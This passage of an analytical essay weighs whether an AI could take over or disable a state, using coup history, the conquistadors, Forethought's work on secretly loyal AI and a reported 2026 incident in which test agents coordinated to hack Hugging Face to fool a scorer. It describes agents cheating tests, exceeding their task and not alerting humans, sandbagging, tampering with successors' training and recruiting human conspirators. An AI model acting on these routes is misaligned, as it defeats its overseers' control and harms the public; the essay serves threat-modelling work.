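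The statistics on this are suggestive at best. O'Rourke finds that about half of the leaders whom the United States covertly installed later lost power through assassination, revolution or a coup. A country had a 5.2 percent chance of a military dispute with the United States in a typical ten-year period. After a successful covert operation the chance was 5.6 percent, so installing a friendly leader seems to have made no difference. After a failed one it was 50 percent. But states try to overthrow governments they already quarrel with. For this and other reasons, Hashimoto's *Poisoned Chalice or Just Poison* (2017) finds many of the results in an earlier article by Downes and O'Rourke "fragile". Downes's *Catastrophic Success* (2023), which covers two centuries of regime changes, also finds that they fail to reduce conflict between the sponsor and the target, and that they make civil war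 more likely.

In Venezuela, for example, American forces captured President Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, and his deputy, Delcy Rodríguez, took over under heavy American pressure. Tarre (2026), in *Venezuela's Best Chance for Democracy*, attributes that pressure to a credible threat of force and American control over the oilfields. But CSIS's *From Regime Change to Regime Management* describes Rodríguez as heavily dependent on two other powerful figures, "the men with the guns", who might break with her if she conceded too much to Washington. According to Brookings' *Just one head of the hydra*, she denounced the American raid as an illegal invasion, softened her tone some hours later and then backtracked.

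An AI's figurehead would face the same pressure. A president who came to office with an AI's help would still depend on soldiers for protection, officials for information and perhaps voters for another term. These groups would make demands on the president without having promised the AI anything.

Still, an AI might control its proxy more firmly than Washington controlled the Shah. O'Rourke finds that the only leaders willing to act as American puppets were those who needed American aid to stay in power, and that this dependence made them easy for opponents to attack. A president could depend just as heavily on an AI to draft decrees and spot plots without the public thinking it strange, and the AI could attend every meeting.

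The arrangement might not need to last. In an online discussion of the Forethought paper on AI-enabled coups, one participant imagined AIs that keep a human leader in place only while that is useful in international politics. A shorter arrangement makes drift less of a problem for the AI, but only if the AI can soon do without the leader's soldiers as well.

### The conquistadors and their allies

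A more dramatic precedent comes from the sixteenth century, when outsiders with no standing ended up ruling empires. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) argues from three such cases that a small force with a modest advantage can sometimes conquer a large part of the world. Kokotajlo is an AI researcher and acknowledges not being a historian.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. He talked his way into Tenochtitlán, the capital of the Aztec empire, and took the emperor hostage. After the city's residents drove the Spaniards out, Cortés came back with an alliance of peoples who resented Aztec rule. By the final assault in 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, so Spaniards made up roughly 1 percent of his army.

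In Peru, Francisco Pizarro arrived with 168 soldiers just as the Inca empire was emerging from a civil war. He ambushed the emperor Atahualpa at a meeting, held him captive for months and gave orders through him. Later he ruled through a puppet emperor, Manco Inca, who eventually escaped and rebelled. The third conqueror, Afonso de Albuquerque, usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers and used local allies to seize ports around the Indian Ocean. Kokotajlo says Albuquerque had completed his plan by 1513, but his attack on Aden failed that year, and he didn't secure Hormuz until 1515.

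Cortés and Pizarro both used obedience that already existed, as a coup does. People who obeyed the emperor went on obeying him while a Spaniard controlled him. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom the governor of Cuba had earlier sent to arrest Cortés, had no emperor to capture when he landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men. Only four of them ever reached Mexico. His failure also counts against Kokotajlo's claim that the conquistadors had few failures. One reader who commented on the essay said that Brazil and parts of Africa had no central government to seize, and that local peoples there played the Europeans off against each other.

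The most common objection is that the conquests succeeded mainly because of disease. Smallpox and other European diseases killed enormous numbers of people in the Americas, who had no immunity to them. An epidemic apparently killed both the previous Inca emperor and his heir, which set off the civil war that Pizarro found when he arrived. If so, the conquests show how vulnerable a society is after a catastrophe, but little about what clever outsiders can do.

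Kokotajlo accepts that disease was part of the explanation but thinks it helped the conquerors mainly by causing chaos. Smallpox reached Mexico after Cortés had taken the emperor hostage, and it struck his allies as well as his enemies. Disease played no part in Albuquerque's victories. Population loss alone doesn't explain Pizarro's victory either, since an empire of ten million that had lost 90 percent of its people would still have outnumbered his men by about 6,000 to one.

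That calculation is incomplete, because an empire that has lost its ruler, many of its commanders and most of its farmers can't use its remaining strength. This objection is very strong for Peru, weaker for Mexico and irrelevant to the Indian Ocean, where Albuquerque took ports, not empires. None of the cases was fast by the standards of a coup. Cortés needed more than two years, and Spain took four decades to subdue the last of the Incas.

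Cortés's alliances are the most useful part of the precedent. The Tlaxcalans, who supplied many of his warriors, had no reason to love Spain, but they hated the Aztecs and saw the Spaniards as a way to beat them. Kokotajlo suggests that an AI might win similarly, by advising one human faction against another and becoming the real ruler by the end of the conflict. But Cortés had his own soldiers and cannon, and claimed to speak for a mighty king. An AI that was only an adviser would have to make itself valuable to its allies without any of these.

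### Whether an AI could find conspirators

The journalist Timothy B. Lee doubted that an AI could get the human help it would need. In *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats*, a 2023 essay in Understanding AI, he accepted that AI might come to think better than people do and might trick some of them into sending it money. But he argued that it would need co-conspirators who would help it for months or years and hide this from their friends and family. People tend to trust old friends and those they have met in person. An AI has no friends, and Lee found it hard to imagine how it could inspire such loyalty in many people.

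Not every human helper has to be loyal. Some might not know what they are part of, some might know and do it for the money, some might believe in the AI, and some might be officials with ambitions of their own. Lee's objection applies much more strongly to some of these groups than to others.

Unwitting helpers are available. RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for physical tasks. Semafor reports that an agent helping to run a convention noticed that beer was running low and paid someone to deliver more. By March, more than 590,000 people had signed up, according to *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026). They were competing for 11,300 open tasks and had completed about 5,500, less than one for every hundred people on the site.

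*I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (Ars Technica, 2026) reports that its writer earned nothing. Becher also relays a complaint that human founders were closely directing some of the supposedly independent agents to advertise their own start-ups. The sign-ups show that a great many people don't mind having software as a boss. The small number of finished jobs mostly shows that AI agents had little work to offer in early 2026, not that people refuse when an AI asks.

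The jobs demand much less of people than a conspiracy does. Someone who counts pigeons in Washington for $30 an hour does something legal, sends in proof and goes home. They are free to talk about it and probably will. A conspirator has to break the law, keep quiet, use judgement when the plan goes wrong and carry on after getting scared.

A person can do something terrible without knowing it. In 2017 two women killed Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at an airport in Malaysia. Both said they thought they were taking part in a prank for a video show. But North Korean agents had recruited and rehearsed them in person, and the deception could work only once. That is a problem for a plot to hold a country, which needs people to keep helping after the news has shown them what they are part of.

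The best evidence against Lee's view that trust requires meeting face to face comes from people who knowingly help for pay. Robert Hanssen, an American FBI agent, sold secrets to Moscow on and off for more than 20 years. He dealt with his Russian handlers by letter and hidden packages, and never told them his name. They paid him in cash, diamonds and money in a Moscow bank, worth about $1.4 million in all. An AI could presumably conduct a correspondence like that.

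However, Hanssen approached the Russians himself, and he knew that they had a long record of paying their spies and keeping quiet about them. He also sold information, which one person can steal alone and deliver in a hidden package. An officer bribed to keep troops in barracks, by contrast, has to explain the decision to other officers, who may not have been bribed.

Believers come closest to the loyalty that Lee thought impossible, and there is already some evidence of it. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, became convinced that the company's chatbot LaMDA was a person with rights. He found it a lawyer and went public, and Google fired him. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, to which many users had become attached, and users protested so strongly that the company restored it for paying customers within days.

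In one violent case, on Christmas Day 2021, a young man named Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth. He had shared the plan with a chatbot he regarded as his girlfriend, and its replies had encouraged him. A judge sentenced him to nine years. But Chail was seriously ill, had thought of the plan himself and held no position useful to anyone plotting a coup.

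Lee's claim that AI cannot inspire devotion now looks too strong. His doubt about a "significant number of people" is more plausible. Most people who are fond of a chatbot do not command troops, and many have close friends or family who could talk them out of keeping a dangerous secret for it.

Lee's objection is weakest for officials with ambitions of their own, because they would not have to be loyal to the AI. Zahedi wanted to be prime minister, and the Tlaxcalans wanted to defeat the Aztecs. A minister who wants to be president might welcome an AI that offers good plans and an accurate list of which generals are unhappy. The minister may think of the AI as a tool, and might be right if someone has built a secret loyalty into it. In the online discussion of its paper, Forethought's side argued that a misaligned AI could "divide and rule" by offering greedy people chances to gain power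 while its own influence grew.

### Persuasion and recruitment

AI systems have become very good at persuading people. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donations show that AI can move people to act at some cost to themselves, not only to change their survey answers.

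Hidden persuasion seems much weaker than open persuasion. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, a chatbot quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point. A single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade people moved it by 21 points.

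An AI that wants conspirators could use open persuasion, which works, but an officer it openly asks to betray the government can report the conversation. Slow, hidden persuasion is safer for the AI but, on this evidence, achieves very little in two months. It might achieve more over years, or with people the AI chose because they were already discontented.

Even an officer who is completely persuaded may not act. In the officer's game, where joining a winning coup is worth 2, the officer joins only if the coup's chance of success is above 55 percent. If an AI persuades the officer to value victory twice as much, at 4, the threshold falls only to 6/13, or about 46 percent. An officer who thinks the coup has a 40 percent chance of success will therefore stay loyal, despite badly wanting it to win. Donors to a charity don't face this problem, because they aren't in danger if other donors don't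 give.

Talking to a huge number of people wouldn't necessarily help an AI recruit plotters. Suppose, for illustration, that one official in 1,000 would agree to join a plot, and one in 100 of those who refuse would report the approach. To find ten recruits, the AI would have to approach about 10,000 officials, and about 100 of them would report it. Any recruiter who looks for rare people by asking everyone has this problem. Human spies avoid it by studying a candidate for a long time before saying anything incriminating. An AI with access to people's messages, or to what they confide in their chatbots, could study candidates on a scale no spy agency has managed, and might then need to approach only a few dozen.

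### What a state can offer its proxies

Foreign sponsors could also make promises that their proxies had reason to believe. After the first coup attempt in Tehran failed, the CIA hid Zahedi from Mosaddegh's police. Once Zahedi was in office, the United States gave his government $45 million in emergency aid. In December 1962, the United States got most of the Bay of Pigs prisoners home by sending Castro food and medicine worth about $53 million. The Soviet Union gave Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer who had spied for it for decades, a home in Moscow when his cover failed.

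An AI acting on its own has no embassy where it can shelter a fugitive and no territory to send one to. It can't issue a passport, bargain openly for a prisoner, or give a new government diplomatic recognition. It might pay people to hide somebody, but they could sell the fugitive to the police for more.

The largest difference is the threat of force. O'Rourke calculates that in US operations in the Western Hemisphere, the US military was on average 217 times the size of the target's. Guatemala's officers gave way to the threat of that military without ever fighting US troops. An AI with no army would have to make other threats, such as exposing secrets or disrupting services. People can easily doubt a threat from an unknown sender until the sender has carried it out once, and doing so would also alert everyone to the danger.

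An AI could try to gain a state's credibility by pretending to act for one. Spy agencies have long recruited people who thought they were working for some other country, and an officer who believed that a great power backed a plot might take risks they would not take for an AI. The deception would fail once the officer needed asylum, which the AI could not grant. Asking a real diplomat from that country a single question could also expose it.

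In some ways an AI might be a better sponsor than a state. It would have no colleagues who could defect, whereas the FBI caught Hanssen after paying a former Russian intelligence officer a reported $7 million for Hanssen's file. It also wouldn't lose interest after an election or recall its officers in a panic. But its conversations might be logged on a company's servers, where an investigator could read them all, and its developer could switch it off or retrain it.

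An ambitious official needs the least from a sponsor, since rank, friends and a party already provide some protection. An AI that could offer only advice would therefore do best with someone nearly strong enough to seize power alone. But that person would also find it easiest to ignore its advice afterwards.

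## When the soldiers and officials are themselves machines

Proxies disappoint their sponsors because they are people who fear their colleagues and want to please the public. If machines did the work of soldiers and officials, an AI might avoid this problem. It would not have to win over a garrison commander, and no clerks would walk out as Berlin's did during the Kapp Putsch of 1920.

### The argument for AI-enabled coups

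Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to fight for them, civil servants to carry out their decisions, and a large workforce to keep the economy going. Any of these people can refuse, which gives them some power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar then suppose that AI becomes better than top human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that it can control robots good enough to replace soldiers. They describe three ways a small group, or one person, could use such AI to do without everyone else.

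The most direct route to a coup is a *singular loyalty*, where AI staff openly obey one leader. Forethought doesn't expect this by default, because there will be pressure to make AI follow the law. But leaders can use the legitimate authority they already have to demand obedient machines. In one of the report's scenarios, an army facing a dangerous rival buys robot soldiers in a hurry. The robots are trained to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody settles which comes first.

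Singular loyalty removes the check that human refusal provided in Seoul. But a robot could also refuse an illegal order. It has no career to lose, and if one refused, thousands of copies probably would too. A well-designed robot army might therefore be harder to misuse than a human one.

It is hard to decide which orders the robots should refuse. South Korea's constitution lets a president declare martial law in an emergency, and the Constitutional Court did not rule on Yoon's declaration until four months later. A robot at the door of the Assembly would have had to obey or refuse that night, and the president might have been one of the people who decided in advance which it would do.

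AI could also have a *secret loyalty*, appearing to serve an institution while working for someone else. Forethought thinks an executive at a leading AI company is most likely to create one. Once AI does most of the company's research, the executive could tell it to build a secret loyalty into the next generation of systems. Each generation would pass the loyalty on, until an army bought weapons that contained it. The army's own tests might come too late, and if the company were far ahead of its rivals, there might be no outsiders skilled enough to detect it.

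In 2025 this would have been very hard to do in secret, because it took a lot of technical work by people who might talk. An executive who relies only on software has no human accomplices who might report the plot.

The third danger is *exclusive access*, where a few people have far more capable AI than anyone else. Factions with similar means can usually keep each other in check, but they couldn't restrain one with a large enough lead. Forethought expects rising costs to reduce the number of leading AI projects, and thinks a project whose AI speeds up its own research could get far ahead of the rest. Inside a project, executives or heads of state might escape the restrictions that apply to ordinary staff.

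*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) raises a similar worry. It points out that the most advanced systems will exist first inside the companies that build them, and that some may never be released. Power could build up inside those companies without the public or the government noticing.

These dangers reinforce each other. An executive with openly loyal AI researchers could use them to create secretly loyal weapons, and a president with exclusive access to the best AI could ask it how to get loyal machines into the army. A plotter might then command a robot force directly, activate its hidden loyalty, break into its controls, or secretly build a new force. The whole army wouldn't need to be automated, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough to carry out a coup.

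Forethought also describes a coup in which the soldiers are still human. Most officers rely on the same AI adviser, and the plotters make it tell all of them at once that the army supports the coup. This is what Singh calls "making a fact", but it works better than a broadcast because each officer hears the news from a source they already consult about everything else. The plan might still fail if officers telephoned each other or the president appeared on television.

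After the coup, machines could replace strikers and, later, the coup's own supporters. In the officer's game, people who expect to be discarded have little reason to join, but a leader with enough machines wouldn't need them.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a parallel argument about dictators, who currently depend on a coalition that can abandon them. A police force and army of loyal drones and robots would end that dependence. It would also give a country's enemies a new reason to launch cyberattacks, because hacking an automated army can give them control of it rather than only weakening it, as bombing would. The paper adds that AI supporters could stay loyal permanently. Religions have lasted for centuries partly because people can copy their scriptures unchanged, and a regime could copy its AI staff in the same way. Consolidating power, which took Myanmar's generals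 years of war, would then be much easier.

### How far automation has gone

Most of these military routes require armed machines that are already in service and can act without human operators. In April 2025, Forethought wrote that military AI was built to follow instructions and that its human operators were responsible for keeping within the law. Armies keep much of their work secret, but no public evidence suggests that any country has since replaced its infantry with autonomous machines.

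For decades, some weapons have fired without a human deciding on each shot. The Phalanx gun, which American warships have carried since 1980, can detect and shoot down incoming missiles by itself. But it is built to defend a ship and could not replace the soldiers who occupy a parliament in a coup.

Ukraine has gone much further in taking soldiers off the battlefield. In December 2024 one of its brigades attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv with drones and ground robots and no infantry. People still operated the machines remotely, and any of them could have refused. Refusing might be harder for them than it was for the troops in Seoul, who met lawmakers and citizens face to face. Some drones can steer themselves over the last stretch to a target, but usually only after a person has chosen it.

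In 2023 the Pentagon promised to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, but by the deadline it had reportedly fielded only hundreds. The US military still has about 1.3 million people on active duty, and its policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that is open to interpretation.

That argument became public in February 2026, when the Pentagon demanded the right to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. Forethought had hoped contract terms would restrain governments, since a government can't change them alone, but a government can still punish a supplier and look for another.

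Ministries have automated far more of their routine decisions. From 2015 to 2019, an Australian scheme known as Robodebt compared welfare records with averaged tax data and demanded money that many recipients did not owe. Officials had previously checked about 20,000 such mismatches a year by hand. Software raised this to as many as 20,000 a week. Some staff objected, but the demands no longer depended on them. A royal commission later called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". The software was very simple, so it doesn't take advanced AI to remove an official's chance to refuse. But ministers and senior officials still ran the scheme, and they could end it.

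Automation has probably gone furthest at the AI companies. According to Stix and colleagues, Google was using AI to generate more than a quarter of its new code in 2024, and by late 2026 AI writes most of the code at the leading companies. Hidden loyalties could therefore start spreading well before any army has robot soldiers. A coup by robot soldiers is still a prediction, and anyone who says it could happen this year would have to show that the necessary robots exist.

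### How people and machines respond to dishonest orders

Machines may also differ from people in which orders they obey. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with small sums of money. Volunteers watched ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for every point reported. About 95 percent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, but only about 15 percent chose full accuracy when they left the reporting to a machine by setting a dial between accuracy and profit.

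With the dial, people could profit from a lie without asking for one. Someone who gave a machine a vague goal and left it to work out the details would also avoid the kind of questions that the colonel in Seoul asked about the helicopters.

In another experiment, 390 people wrote instructions telling someone else how to report dice rolls, and the researchers gave these instructions to people and to language models. In a tax version, undeclared income meant less money for the Red Cross. Human agents carried out roughly 25 to 40 percent of the fully dishonest instructions, although they earned more by complying. The models carried out about 95 percent in the dice game and about 60 percent in the tax game.

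Köbis and colleagues found that warnings reduced cheating at dice, but three of the four models still usually cheated after a general reminder about fairness and integrity. The most effective warning was an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed directly after the instruction. This suggests that telling robots to respect a constitution may not protect it, because nobody can list every illegal order in advance.

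These percentages shouldn't be applied to a coup. The most anyone could earn from the dice was 60 cents, and a model that misreports a die roll might well refuse to help arrest a parliament. The models tested were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, which newer systems have since overtaken. The findings about which agents people choose may be more durable. When people could choose an agent by its record, they preferred dishonest ones, and they chose fully dishonest machines more readily than fully dishonest humans. A president who wanted compliant robots could similarly compare systems and pick the most compliant.

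### What changes when the AI acts for itself

Obedient machines are useful to a would-be dictator, but not necessarily to an AI that wants power for itself. A president can ask a defence ministry for robots that put presidential orders first, and may get them. An AI holds no office that would let it ask for this. It could benefit from the robots' loyalty to the president only by controlling or deceiving the president, or by sending the robots orders in the president's name.

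Exclusive access also works differently. An AI doesn't need anyone's permission to use its own abilities, but it does need computing power and time to work unobserved, and its developer controls both. The developer may provide them unintentionally. Stix and colleagues describe a company that automates its research with an AI, unaware that the AI is scheming, or covertly pursuing its own goals. The AI could gather resources during its normal work. It could also deliberately perform badly on tests to hide how capable it was, as Forethought fears secretly loyal systems might.

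Secret loyalty carries over best from the human case to the AI one. Nobody would have to plant it, since training can produce unintended goals, and investigators would then have no guilty executive to find. But an accidental goal could easily differ from one generation of systems to the next. An AI that wanted its successors to share its goals would have to interfere with their training, without an executive to tell the security staff to ignore it. In the LessWrong discussion of the report, someone from Forethought suggested that making such interference difficult could be "pretty crucial".

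### Whether a human coup makes AI takeover easier

Participants in the same discussion disagreed about whether preventing human coups might do more harm than good. One suggested that a human coup might be the best thing that could happen if it were a tenth as bad as an AI takeover and prevented one by ending the race to build more powerful AI.

Whether a human coup does more good than harm depends on what would have happened without it. Suppose an AI takeover destroys all the value of the future and a human takeover destroys 10 percent of it. Across 100 possible futures in which a human seizes power, the total loss equals the value of 10 whole futures. The coups therefore do good on balance only if more than 10 of those 100 futures would otherwise have ended in AI takeover.

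Another participant agreed that AI takeover would be less likely after a successful human coup, but thought this was mostly because it had been unlikely all along. Anyone who uses AI to seize power has to trust it, since most humans oppose the plan and can't be asked to supervise. An AI with its own ambitions could keep the power, so one that hands it over was probably already well aligned. Without the coup, there might have been no takeover of any kind. On this view, the number of futures in which the coup prevents an AI takeover could easily be below 10.

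A reply questioned whether handing over power proves much. A misaligned AI that found a human leader useful for taking over the United States might still need the leader for some time afterward. Competition between countries could also continue after the coup. A country where such a coup was possible would already have neglected basic precautions, some of which also guard against AI takeover.

Forethought's side added that plotters would take terrible risks. They might train AI to hide its loyalties and pass inspections, put it into the army without proper safeguards, and carry out plans they did not fully understand. This seems the most persuasive point in the exchange, because it applies even to coups that fail. Plotters have to disable the checks that would reveal whether the AI is also deceiving them.

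The assumption that human rule would be less bad than AI rule is also questionable. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* leans towards the view that it would be worse, partly because people who are willing to seize power are more likely than others to be vengeful or sadistic.

The participants did not settle how to distinguish a human takeover from an AI takeover. Their hard case was a leader who believes they are in charge while the AI is almost certain to end up in control. One way to draw the line is to ask who would win if the leader and the AI disagreed about something important, such as whether to switch the AI off. By that test, the hard case is already an AI takeover, even if the two never disagree. The leader might not be able to find out who would win without starting such a conflict.

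Many precautions, including security against tampering and audits for hidden goals, work against both dangers. A possible exception raised in the discussion is merging all advanced AI work into one national project, which might make AI takeover less likely but would give a great deal of power to whoever ran the project.

### Whether machines would fall in line

Officers in a coup have to guess what other officers will do. Copies of one AI model may hardly need to guess, since a copy can reason that others in the same position will make the same decision. If enough of the army consists of these copies, any copy that decides to join can expect the coup to succeed, and they wouldn't need a radio broadcast to make this common knowledge.

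Suppose a coup needs 45 percent of the force to join, and all copies of a model decide alike:

| Who makes up the force | Separate decisions to join that the coup needs |
|---|---|
| 1,000 human officers with equal commands | 450 |
| Copies of one model | 1 |
| Three models, each a third of the force | 2 |
| Five models, each a fifth of the force | 3 |

Forethought recommends that armies buy AI from several independent suppliers. The table shows why this helps, but also that it gives much less protection than 1,000 officers would. Even two or three models would have to find out each other's intentions, and one that opposed the plan could report it. A model asked to help another company's AI would also have to decide, as an officer would, whether to trust the future ruler's promises. All of this assumes that the models are independent, but developers who use similar data and methods, or train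 on each other's outputs, might produce models that think alike.

Copies of the same model won't always make the same decision. A robot guarding a barracks and one outside a parliament receive different orders and see different things, so they could reach different conclusions. Their similarity also helps the people who inspect them, who can test one copy to learn about the others. An army can ask a copy whether it would join a coup in a thousand invented situations, which it couldn't do with a colonel, but the answers can't be trusted if the model can tell that it is being tested.

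### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, many AI agents worked together without permission or a commander. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of them on a test of hacking skill and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the events for the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI gave the investigators access to the records and did not pay them.

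The agents were trying to pass the test. Many had tasks they couldn't complete in the permitted way, so they looked for ways to cheat. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool it.

Leaders soon emerged, though nobody had appointed them. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments, and others that received them passed parts of the work on. Wijk and colleagues traced 30 randomly chosen agents and found that 9 had received work that originated with the first agent. Different agents later took charge of the attack. The group also developed rules about who owned a piece of work and who could veto a plan. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.

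The agents' coordination was far from perfect. One gave others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and went ahead when none replied. Some ignored requests to wait, and one complained that somebody had overwritten its group's work. Because anyone could post under any name, agents sometimes mistook one another's identity. Some began signing their messages cryptographically, but at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. An impostor might have been able to direct some of these agents, as the Captain of Köpenick directed soldiers by wearing an officer's uniform.

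The agents joined the attack in a way that resembled a coup. At first, about 20 percent of those using the shared message board took part. After one agent publicly showed a working way in, the share rose to over 90 percent within hours. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some wondered whether it was ethical. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found one agent that declined to take part at all. Three to six considered alerting humans, but none did.

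About 95 percent of the agents were copies of a single unreleased model, yet most joined only after seeing a demonstration and finding out what the others were doing. This counts against the idea that copies need no public signal. But the agents may have needed the signal mostly to learn that a promising opportunity existed, whereas officers in a coup want to know which side will win.

They also had much less to lose than soldiers who expect to be shot if a coup fails. In the officer's game, an officer who joins a failed coup loses 6. If he lost nothing, joining would be worthwhile at any chance of success above zero, so we should expect nearly everyone to join. Some agents did risk their own tasks to get information for the group, occasionally after others had pressed them hard, but several of these agents thought they had already ruined their chances of passing.

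The 90 percent figure covers only agents that were active on the message board. Most of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched never used it, and nobody knows how they would have behaved if they had. A researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to cooperate with other agents in some situations, which might explain much of their helpfulness. They may even have treated each other's requests as instructions. If so, the obedience that Köbis and colleagues found in machines could help an AI as well as a human, provided the AI can get its orders to other machines.

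The incident offers little support for the hope that different models will report one another. Most of the remaining 5 percent of the agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, and they joined in too. But OpenAI had made both models, and neither had the job of watching the other. Some of the agents that considered raising the alarm also saw no easy way to do it. A rival company's model might behave differently if it had instructions to look for misconduct and somebody to report it to.

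The agents did not try to take over anything resembling a state, and the investigation did not cover whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. They also depended entirely on computers run by OpenAI. Early on 12 July a large share of them, including the leaders of the attack, stopped at the same moment, probably because of some outside process, and the attack soon faded. According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, OpenAI discovered the attack only later, after separate activity by other agents set off an alarm on 19 July.

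The investigators, Wijk and colleagues, had too many records to read themselves, so they used AI to analyse most of them. The AI was GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They did not notice it lying to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

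## Taking over a state compared with disabling it

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no use for a government, and an AI that wanted power over humanity might not need one. Coup-makers need a working state, since a general who wrecked the army and the ministries would have no means of ruling. An AI might only need to make sure that nobody could stop it or switch it off, and disabling the state might be enough.

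If an AI aimed to disable a state rather than take it over, the difficulties that defeat coups would offer much less protection. Soldiers' refusal to obey would matter little if the AI didn't need their obedience. But AI runs on electricity and chips that people supply, so an AI that broke too much could destroy itself along with its opponents.

### Power over people and power to do things

"Power" has two meanings here. *Power-over* is the ability to get other people to do what they otherwise wouldn't, and *power-to* is the ability to do a wide range of things oneself. A general who stages a coup gains power over the country. A researcher who gets rich by curing cancer gains the power to do many things, and so do the patients who recover.

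Bales (2024) points out in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that a simple argument about AI confuses power-to with power over others. The argument is that humans will lose power because AI systems with almost any goal will seek it, since money and technology help with almost any goal. But money and technology are forms of power-to, which one party can gain without anyone else losing it. Somebody has to lose only when one party gains illegitimate power over another, which Bales calls *domination*. A good basketball coach has power over the players without dominating them, because they agreed to it and benefit from it.

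The argument therefore needs another step explaining how the AI's gain becomes humanity's loss. Besides domination, Bales describes two forms this loss could take. In *incapacitation*, people lose the ability to build decent lives, for example because they can't get food or shelter. In *disenfranchisement*, humanity loses its influence over where civilisation goes. People could suffer one without the other. If AI systems used most of the galaxy's resources and left us the Earth, we might live very well and still have no say in nearly everything that happened.

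An AI could cause these losses by controlling people, either to use their labour or to keep them from interfering, or by taking the land, energy and factories that people need. A mine that poisons a river can ruin a village downstream without anyone giving the villagers an order. The history of coups is about controlling people, so it offers little evidence about an AI that takes resources and ignores the people who were using them.

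How much power an AI would take depends on its goals. Bales contrasts a trading program that must advise on one stock within the next minute with one that must make as much money as possible, forever. Only the second has much reason to take everything. Bales leaves open whether AI systems will have such sweeping goals, but guesses that they won't seek power insatiably.

Controlling people makes sense only for an AI in what Bales calls the "Goldilocks zone", where it is strong enough to overpower people but still needs their work or is vulnerable to their resistance. A weaker AI would fail, and a much stronger one might not need to control them. Coups are most informative about an AI in this zone, if the zone exists. Even in the zone, force may not be the AI's best option. Countries often benefit from each other's labour more cheaply through trade than through war, and people under attack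 would fight back, perhaps with AI of their own.

### Four aims an AI might have

A claim about AI takeover can mean at least four different things, and coups are much better evidence about some of them than others.

| The AI's aim | Whose cooperation it needs | What carries over from coups |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling through the state | Soldiers, police and officials at every level | Nearly everything |
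| Coercing the state | A few leaders, and the staff who obey them | The need to be believed, and the leaders' need for compliance |
| Disabling the state | Nobody in the government | The value of keeping opponents from coordinating |
| Doing without humans | Nobody, once machines do all the work | Very little |

An AI that wanted to rule through the state would have the problem Kapp had in Berlin, where he held the offices but could not get the staff to work.

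Coercion avoids part of this problem because the existing government stays in place and gives the orders. On 14 May 1940 German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam, killing roughly 1,000 people in a country of about 9 million. The Germans threatened to bomb Utrecht next, and the Dutch commander surrendered the same day. His soldiers obeyed his order to lay down their arms, so the Germans did not need legitimacy of their own. But the Dutch had to believe the threat, and a threat is easier to believe with bombers overhead and troops already in the country.

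A government that gives in also has to get its own staff to accept the decision. On the night of 14 August 1945, after Emperor Hirohito had decided to surrender, a group of Japanese officers who wanted to keep the war going occupied the palace grounds and searched for the recording of his surrender speech. The coup failed by morning because the general commanding the Tokyo region refused to join it. Leaders who gave in to an AI's threats might face officers like these, and few such leaders would have an emperor's authority.

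Disabling a state means preventing it from acting, for example by disrupting its communications, and doesn't require anyone to obey the attacker. One of the *Infinite Potential* exercises run by RAND, an American research organisation, is about an attack of this kind. Players played the US president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack. About a week into the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were behind it and were undermining economies and militaries, in RAND's words, "without known motives".

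No coup could work like that, because plotters have to announce who has won. An AI that only wanted to disable a government could stay silent, and the government would not know what to offer it or whom to threaten. The exercise is useful for studying how officials might react, but RAND invented the attack, so the exercise is not evidence that AI agents could carry out such an attack.

People may get used to a new ruler over time, but they try to restore power after a cut. In 2015 hackers with suspected ties to Russia cut off electricity to about 200,000 Ukrainians, and utility workers restored it within a few hours by bypassing the computers. An attacker who wanted to keep a country disabled would have to do damage faster than people could fix it.

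Timothy B. Lee gives this example in Understanding AI as one of the three most significant attacks of its kind in 15 years, chosen on an expert's advice. He thinks that even if AI made such attacks 100 times more common and 10 times more damaging, they would be a nuisance rather than a threat to human existence. That would be about 20 large attacks a year, which a rich country could probably survive. But an AI attempting a takeover would have no reason to spread them evenly over the year. Twenty at once, with the repair crews' own communications down, would be much harder to recover from.

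### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

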